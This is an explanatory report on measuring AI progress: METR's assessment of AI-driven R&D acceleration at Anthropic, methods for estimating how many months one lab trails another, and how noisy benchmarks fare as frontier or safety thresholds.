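The most detailed outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the evaluation group METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research and development (R&D), and whether anything was likely to stop it.

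METR's summary of the data it received, which Zvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers;
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and how much computing power it used;
- headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents;
- internal staff surveys and analyses of how much AI speeds up the work.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It therefore relied largely on data Anthropic collected. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic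 gave it free use of its models for the work.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

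That is a serious limitation, because even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about it. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement far more than they would with a public benchmark.

A separate arrangement may make future checks easier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to many internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports, and METR can publicly challenge those redactions. McCandlish said the November assessment was not part of this arrangement.

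### About twice the earlier pace

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Taking its other evidence into account, METR's overall conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the average pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison is with the average over those 19 months, although some news reports described the result as twice the pace of a year earlier.

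The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica reports that different choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or rivals may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them would hide some of Anthropic's progress. Since either explanation could be right, the 1.4 figure is a reason for caution about 1.9 but not a correction to it.

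METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's index gives this some support, since Claude 3 Opus took the lead on it just before METR's comparison period began, but OpenAI was ahead by the end. A company that falls behind and then catches up will speed up even if the frontier moves steadily, so Anthropic's doubled pace is not evidence that the whole industry's pace doubled.

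AECI also consists mainly of tasks that are easy to grade, so it may rise faster than performance on work that requires judgement. But Infobae reports that METR may have underestimated the speed-up if automating more research tasks is further speeding up progress.

### What the unreleased models added

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. These models also helped distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-time jump.

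Suppose Anthropic's old trend was 15.5 points a year. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump of six points, later models should stay about six points above that trend. If the pace instead rose to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025, the gap should keep growing:

| Explanation | Points above the old trend, April 2026 | Points above the old trend, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump at Mythos Preview | 6 | 6 |
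| Faster pace since October 2025 | 7 | 14 |

In April, a sustained change in pace and a single jump predicted almost the same score, so Mythos Preview couldn't have separated the two explanations. By October their predictions were eight points apart. The newer internal models fit a sustained change better, as Zvi argues. But there are only a few of these models, nobody outside the developer can check their scores, and several smaller jumps could look much like a sustained change over one year.

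Epoch AI's index of released models shows no sign of a speed-up after February 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 29 points in the 23 months from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, and by about 8.5 in the seven months from Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.1. The rate in both periods was roughly 15 points a year. This crude comparison uses only three models, and its dividing date is four months later than METR's, so it doesn't contradict METR's result. But it shows how much the case for a continuing speed-up depends on Anthropic's own tests and unreleased models.

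The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives training dates for three recent models, using METR's names for them. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

Most public trends use launch dates instead. Suppose a new model scores 29 points above Anthropic's best model of October 2025 and finishes training a year after that model's launch. The pace is then 29 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace of 15.5. If the new model launches two months later, the pace between launch dates is about 25 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one. Using training dates for new models and launch dates for old ones would therefore exaggerate the speed-up, so a fair comparison needs training dates for the older models as well.

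### What caused the speed-up

A slope ratio measures how much the pace changed, and it would be the same whether the cause was AI assistance, better ideas, more staff or more computing power. METR used its other data to look for the cause.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not responsible for the doubled pace. Anthropic could still have been increasing its training compute. If a company triples its training compute every year, that growth may add a similar number of points each year, contributing to progress without speeding it up. Compute would have had to start growing much faster to explain a doubled pace. METR had figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work, so it was in a much better position to judge this than outsiders who inferred the size of Mythos Preview from its price.

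METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, AI contributes about 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the estimate of pace. METR called it substantially uncertain, and Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped researchers with their work and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

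METR also found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

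Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An earlier poll with similar problems gave a figure of about four times for Mythos Preview. Its 130 respondents took part voluntarily, chose from a fixed list of answers, and could have been influenced by an example in the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

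People asked how much more they achieve may also report how much faster they work instead. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. A researcher who can now run three experiments in the time one used to take may run some that weren't worth doing.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity wouldn't translate directly into a pace of progress. Cotra treats progress as coming partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If w is the share that came from better methods before the speed-up, and methods now improve m times as fast while growth in compute stays the same, then:

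overall pace = (1 − w) + w × m

For the overall pace to double, m must be 3 if w is a half, or 2.5 if w is two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods also requires computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't automatically increase. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In this model, making methods improve m times as fast takes m² times as much effective labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much. She raises this to about 10 because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the model is rough and the survey is weak, so they could easily agree by chance.

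Estimates of how much a staff speed-up quickens overall progress vary widely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that a fourfold speed-up of staff would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40 times. By that estimate, even a true twelvefold uplift wouldn't be enough. The polls therefore can't show whether the pace doubled, even if every answer was honest.

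### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether the pace has doubled matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it ties to its models' abilities. Cotra describes two conditions for "dramatic acceleration" in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
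- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to compute or other inputs.

Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR examined both the public report and a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but says those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

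METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. One reason was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's later findings suggest that this happened.

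By early November, Anthropic had changed its position, warning in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

Her reading is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. The condition about causes is probably met, since it requires only that AI is a plausible explanation. The doubling is less certain, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below 2. METR also compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, a doubling on METR's measure would be only 1.7 times the policy's baseline. However,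 the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the condition before any measurement confirms it.

The August comparison, with how fast the work would go without AI, would give a different answer. METR's central guesses are that Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, and would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution to the speed-up. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. Someone using METR's figures could therefore find a doubling or not, depending on whether they compared Anthropic's pace with its old pace or with its pace without AI.

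McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. To resolve these differences, Anthropic would need to state which earlier period it counts as having the fastest sustained rate, how it dates unreleased models, and how much the result changes without its internal benchmarks.

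## How far one laboratory is behind another in months

Saying that one laboratory is four months behind another means converting a difference in scores into time. The two common ways to do this can give different answers from the same data.

### Matching dates and dividing gaps

The matching method looks for the day when the leader first reached the follower's score:

lag = D − T

Here D is the follower's launch date and T is the earliest date on which any leading model scored at least as high.

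The division method starts from the two scores on one day and asks how long the frontier would take to cover the distance:

lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ frontier's growth in points a year

Suppose a laboratory launches a model on 7 February 2026 that scores 150 on the ECI. GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August 2025, so matching gives a lag of six months. According to data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the leader on 7 February was GPT-5.3 Codex, with 155.9. At the frontier's recent growth of 14 points a year, the 5.9-point gap equals about five months. If an edition of the index put the leader at 155.6, the lag would be 4.8 months.

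The two methods would agree if the frontier always grew at its average pace, but it had gained slightly less than usual since August. Applying both to real models from the same data gives these lags:

| Model | Launched | ECI | First rival to reach that score | Matching (months) | Leader's ECI at launch | Division (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 149.89 | GPT-5 | 3.6 | 153.45 | 3.1 |
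| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 | GPT-5 | 8.0 | 157.73 | 6.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 155.11 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 157.73 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April 2026 | 156.18 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8 | 157.73 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 157.73 | 5.3 |

Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 1.7 points higher, but its lag by matching is three months shorter. This is because the frontier stood at 150 from August until 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.45, and any score between those two values counts as matching Gemini 3 Pro. If the invented model had scored 150.1 instead of 150, its lag by matching would have fallen from six months to 2.7 months, while its lag by division would have changed by less than three days.

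Division has a different weakness because it depends on the leader's latest score. A single big jump by the leader lengthens the estimated lag at once, even if the frontier later returns to its old trend. Matching leaves out any progress the leader has made since passing the follower's level.

The margins of error are also wide. GLM-5.1's 90% interval runs from 147.6 to 157.1. Matching the low end to the other models' central scores gives a lag of eight months, and matching the high end gives a lag of one month. Errors that the models share would partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

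A lag measures how far behind a laboratory is on a single day. Anthropic was 3.6 months behind with Opus 4.5, level with the frontier ten weeks later with Opus 4.6, and behind again, by 1.8 months, with Opus 4.7.

### Starting and stopping a clock

An analyst can track how a lag changes over time by choosing a series of levels, such as every five points on a benchmark, and measuring how long after the leader the follower reaches each one. When comparing open-weight with closed models, the lag at each level is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so.

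If one open model passes several levels set by one closed model, the analyst should count the waits only once, because they are a single piece of evidence. The benchmark must also include scores for the main open and closed models, because a missing model can make a wait look too long or too short.

The following example is invented, and the analyst is looking at it in July 2026:

| Level | Leader passed it | Follower passed it | Wait |
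|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | January 2025 | April 2025 | 3 months |
| 55 | May 2025 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| 60 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| 65 | October 2025 | Not yet | At least 9 months |
| 70 | January 2026 | Not yet | At least 6 months |

The three finished waits average four months. Even if the follower passed both remaining levels immediately, the average over all five would be 5.4 months. Leaving out the unfinished waits makes the follower look closer than it is, because the levels that take longest are the most likely to be unfinished. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, also works here. It gives a median wait of six months, compared with three for the finished waits alone.

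An analyst who plots the waits must also decide whether to date them by the leader's model or the follower's. If they are dated by the leader's model, each point shows how long the follower went without matching a new advance. The last finished wait is then the three months after the leader's August 2025 model, and leaving out the unfinished waits would make the follower appear to be catching up.

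Each point on the chart is placed at the date of the follower's model and shows how many months earlier the leader had reached the same level. Levels the follower hasn't reached yet can't bias these points, so recent points are comparable with older ones. But the chart stops in November 2025, so it doesn't show that the follower has been falling further behind since then.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had measured 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April. Moonshot had yet to match either score, so on this test it was at least three months behind GPT-5.5 and at least three and a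 half months behind Claude Mythos Preview.

### One model with lags from two to eight months

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. How far behind it was depends on the tests:

- On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies the matching method to every open model that beat all earlier open ones.
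- On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.
- On narrow hacking tasks run by the British AI Security Institute, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026)).
- On CAISI's own tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

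CAISI (2026) made both the comparison on DeepSeek's benchmarks and the comparison on its own. Its method resembles the ECI's but works with individual tasks and gives them all the same slope. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high.

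V4 Pro's shortfall is concentrated in a few tests. It equalled or beat Opus 4.6 on the science test FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was within five points on two others. It was far behind on the remaining three:

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | No |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | No |
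| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | Yes |

Two of the three tests are private, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained towards well-known tests. But the third is public, and both PortBench and the hacking challenges require a model to work through many steps with tools. V4 Pro may simply be weaker at that kind of work. The mathematics tests add little information about the lag, because GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on them. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to make V4 Pro look bad.

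Inflated self-reporting probably explains less than the choice of tests does. In March, SPAR (2026) found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. Similar inflation on both sides would largely cancel out in a comparison.

Estimates of the lag also depend on which earlier model counts as the match. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the British results as placing V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Matching V4 Pro to the first model at least as good, which is Opus 4.5, gives a lag of five months. Someone who judged GPT-5 to be closer would get eight and a half months.

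### The estimates side by side

Most of the recent estimates are for open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for overall ability and for hacking for that model, which was released on 16 June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, including one from a cyber version of the ECI and one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

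| Date in 2026 | Source | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open models since January | ECI | 4 on average |
| 17 June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking: narrow tasks | 4 |
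| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking: simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| 23 September | Epoch AI | Open models | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |

The table doesn't show a trend. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the July estimate left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst. The hacking estimates rose from about four months to six or seven, but the higher ones are for a different model and use different tests. AISI makes a roughly like-for-like comparison and reports that the lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

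AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show how much the type of task matters even within one field. The model matched Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks on whole networks, which take many steps in sequence. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

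Epoch AI's four-month average is harder to interpret. It corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, but at 14 points a year that would be 6.9 months. Matching also gives more than four months for the open models checked here: 5.7 for Kimi K2.5, launched on 27 January, 8.0 for GLM-5.1 and 5.0 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI may count scores within the margin of error as equal, which would shorten the lag, but that is only a guess.

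Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points, which it compared to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May edition, those two models are only 2.7 points apart. The scores have changed so much that the rise from 7 points to 8 is not evidence that the gap is widening.

The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between Chinese and American models, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The current gap may differ from that average.

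Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported on a 5 October analysis that put the best Chinese models just 3% behind. The figure came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Later that month, the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 45% below the leader's 58. Converting these percentages to months would require the dates when a leading model first scored 81.1 on LiveBench and 32 on the Artificial Analysis index.

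By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, 47 to 65, though part of that gap comes from the index's switch to version 5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese laboratories have less access to advanced chips and American laboratories are making their models harder to copy.

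### Models that laboratories hold back

Nearly all of these estimates use launch dates. If the leader and the follower hold their models back for different lengths of time, the lag between launches differs from the lag in capability. Suppose two models of equal ability launch six months apart. The follower was eight months behind if the leader held its model back for three months and the follower for one, and four months behind if those delays were reversed.

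Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview more than three months before the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, so public launch dates probably understated Anthropic's lead during those months. A rival that matched Fable 5 six months after its launch would seem to be six months behind, although Anthropic would have had a model at that level for more than nine months.

Laboratories that are behind also delay releases. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service up to 11 days before it planned to publish the weights. The earlier date is better for measuring a laboratory's ability, but the release of the weights matters more to someone defending a computer network, because from then on nobody can withdraw the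 model or reliably monitor its use.

### What it would take to catch up

A lag looks backwards. It doesn't show how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the follower's own pace. If the leader stopped improving today, then:

time to catch up = gap in points ÷ follower's growth in points a year

A laboratory that is 8 points behind and gains 14 points a year would need almost seven months to reach the leader's current score. If it gained 7 points a year, it would need almost 14 months. If both laboratories keep improving at the same rate, the one behind never catches up, however short the lag.

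The size of the gap matters in the debate over whether American companies can slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Even an agreed number of months would be a poor guide to how long a pause could last, since Chinese laboratories might progress faster or slower once they no longer had new American models to follow.

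Laboratories that are behind might slow down partly because of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on it heavily, though several of those laboratories deny this. A follower that depends on distillation can stay close behind but can't take the lead. Distillation may also explain why the lag varies between fields, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests for hacking. American models often refuse to write attacks, so followers may have fewer examples to learn from.

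A lag in months also does not show how much each laboratory spent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Qian adds that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A short lag despite such a gap in resources could mean that the follower is very efficient, or that copying is much cheaper than inventing. These explanations lead to very different predictions about what would happen if the follower got more chips.

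A lag in months doesn't measure how useful or dangerous the follower's model is. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a buyer with a large budget for attempts might prefer the weaker model. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

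## What one benchmark can and cannot say as a frontier threshold

A frontier threshold is a score above which people treat a model as belonging to the most capable class. Journalists and investors use such thresholds to call a model frontier-class. Companies and regulators may use them to decide when extra safety duties begin, and some people use them to declare that a model has reached general intelligence. A score can be good enough for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another, because some of these claims are broader than others and some mistakes do more harm.

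### Kimi's two-point lead

In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* still listed Kimi first in late November, with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

Kimi leads by only four successes. With 66 tasks and three tries at each, those percentages match 133, 129 and 127 successes in 198 attempts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also counts for only 10% of the index, so a two-point lead adds just 0.2 index points.

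Other runs produce a different order. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which reported the release of Kimi's weights on 5 November, includes a comparison table that seems to come from Moonshot, since several of its tests are internal to the company. In that table, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 66.4% to 65.7%. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, ±3.1 for variation between runs. Artificial Analysis must have scored it at 64.1% or lower, because it isn't in their top three. With a frontier threshold of 65%, Opus 5.5 would pass in one of these runs and fail in the other two.

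The choice of test matters much more than these small differences, as some other rows of the same table show:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 73.3% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 39.4% | 65.8% | 60.9% |
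| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 38.1% | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |

A threshold of 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would admit Kimi and exclude Astra. The same threshold on Terminal-Bench-Science would do the opposite, even though both tests have models work through a command line. IT之家 also reports that Kimi ranked 13th on Arena's board for agents, which infers how well a model did from signals in users' real sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands, rather than from votes. So there is good evidence that Kimi is among the best models at some practical software work but well behind at science and academic questions. Calling it a frontier model without naming the kind of work would hide that weakness.

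### How often luck clears the bar

Even on the right test, a model can pass or fail by luck. Suppose a test has 43 independent problems, as many as the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, and a model counts as frontier-class if it solves at least 22. Let p be its true success rate, meaning the share it would solve of a very large set of similar problems. The chance of passing is then:

P(pass) = sum over k from 22 to 43 of C(43, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(43 − k)

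Here C(43, k) is the number of ways to choose which k problems the model solves. If five equally good models take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − P(pass))⁵.

| True success rate | One model passes | At least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2% | 10% |
| 40% | 9% | 38% |
| 45% | 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 55% | 75% | 99.9% |

A model with a true rate of 45% should fail, but it passes about one time in four. Among five such models, at least one will probably pass. A model with a true rate of 55% wrongly fails just as often as the 45% model wrongly passes.

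The figures for five models are somewhat too high if all five face the same 43 problems. A set that happens to be easy for one model is probably easy for the others, so their chances of passing by luck are not independent. Running each problem several times reduces the noise between runs but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of problems, whereas using more problems does help. If the passing score is 50%, a test needs about 270 independent problems before a model with a true success rate of 45% passes only one time in 20.

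### Choosing the test and changing it

Choosing which scores to report can add to this luck. Kimi has or ties for the best score on about a third of the 47 rows in the table that IT之家 published, so someone could pick a row to support either calling it the leading model or dismissing it. The full table is much more informative than any single row, although it leaves out some rivals' scores.

Once a threshold matters, developers also have a reason to train for it. Suppose training on similar tasks raises a model's true rate on the 43-problem test from 45% to 51% without making it better at other work. Its chance of passing would then rise from 25% to about 55%. Terminal-Bench marks its public tasks with a string of text so that developers can exclude them from training data, but developers can still train on tasks of the same kind.

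A model can also cross a fixed threshold because the test changed. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, so several models could have crossed a fixed threshold without improving. The agents' ranking stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.958).

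The move to Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a similar effect. The new version gave every task an eight-hour limit, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that models refused to do and two whose solutions were public. According to Snorkel AI, the best score on version 3.0 was 42.7%, by Claude Opus 5, which scores 53.9% on version 4.0. A threshold of 50% would have excluded Opus 5 in July and admitted it in August, though some of the difference in scores may come from the settings used.

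Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show whether old scores still hold. A change in the first number means models must be rerun, a change in the second means existing answers must be regraded, and a change in the third leaves scores valid. Scores on composite indexes also depend on the version. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. By that standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a frontier model on version 4.3.2, where it scored 55, but not on version 5.

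### When a score triggers a safety duty

When a threshold triggers a safety duty, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than restricting a safe one. Companies also need similar triggers, or the same ability will lead to strict safeguards at one company and none at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking, which brought extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it required no safeguards for Mythos Preview's greater hacking ability, though Anthropic chose to restrict access to the model.

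Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor for hacking that applies when a model completes the whole attack at least once within 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Erring toward applying the floor is sensible, but ten attempts are too few for a score of zero to be reliable. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten about one time in nine, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0 out of 10 doesn't establish that it was below GPT-5.5.

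Their paper treats the automation of AI research differently, because nobody can yet estimate the harm it might cause. It uses the pace of progress instead. The three main developers' policies had these triggers when Anterola and colleagues compared them:

| Developer | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the pace expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
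| OpenAI | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Google DeepMind gives no number. The other two are closer than they look. A year at twice the normal pace yields 12 extra months of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal pace. Anterola and colleagues take the second as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted. Their test compares a company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one that is at least three months older:

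recent pace = (newest score − earlier score) ÷ (newest date − earlier date)

The model crosses the threshold if:

recent pace ÷ baseline pace ≥ 5

They suggest measuring scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and taking the baseline from the company's own trend, either in 2024 or from 2018 to 2024. The baseline period has to stay fixed because, if it moved forward, steadily accelerating progress would raise the baseline too, and the test might never detect a break.

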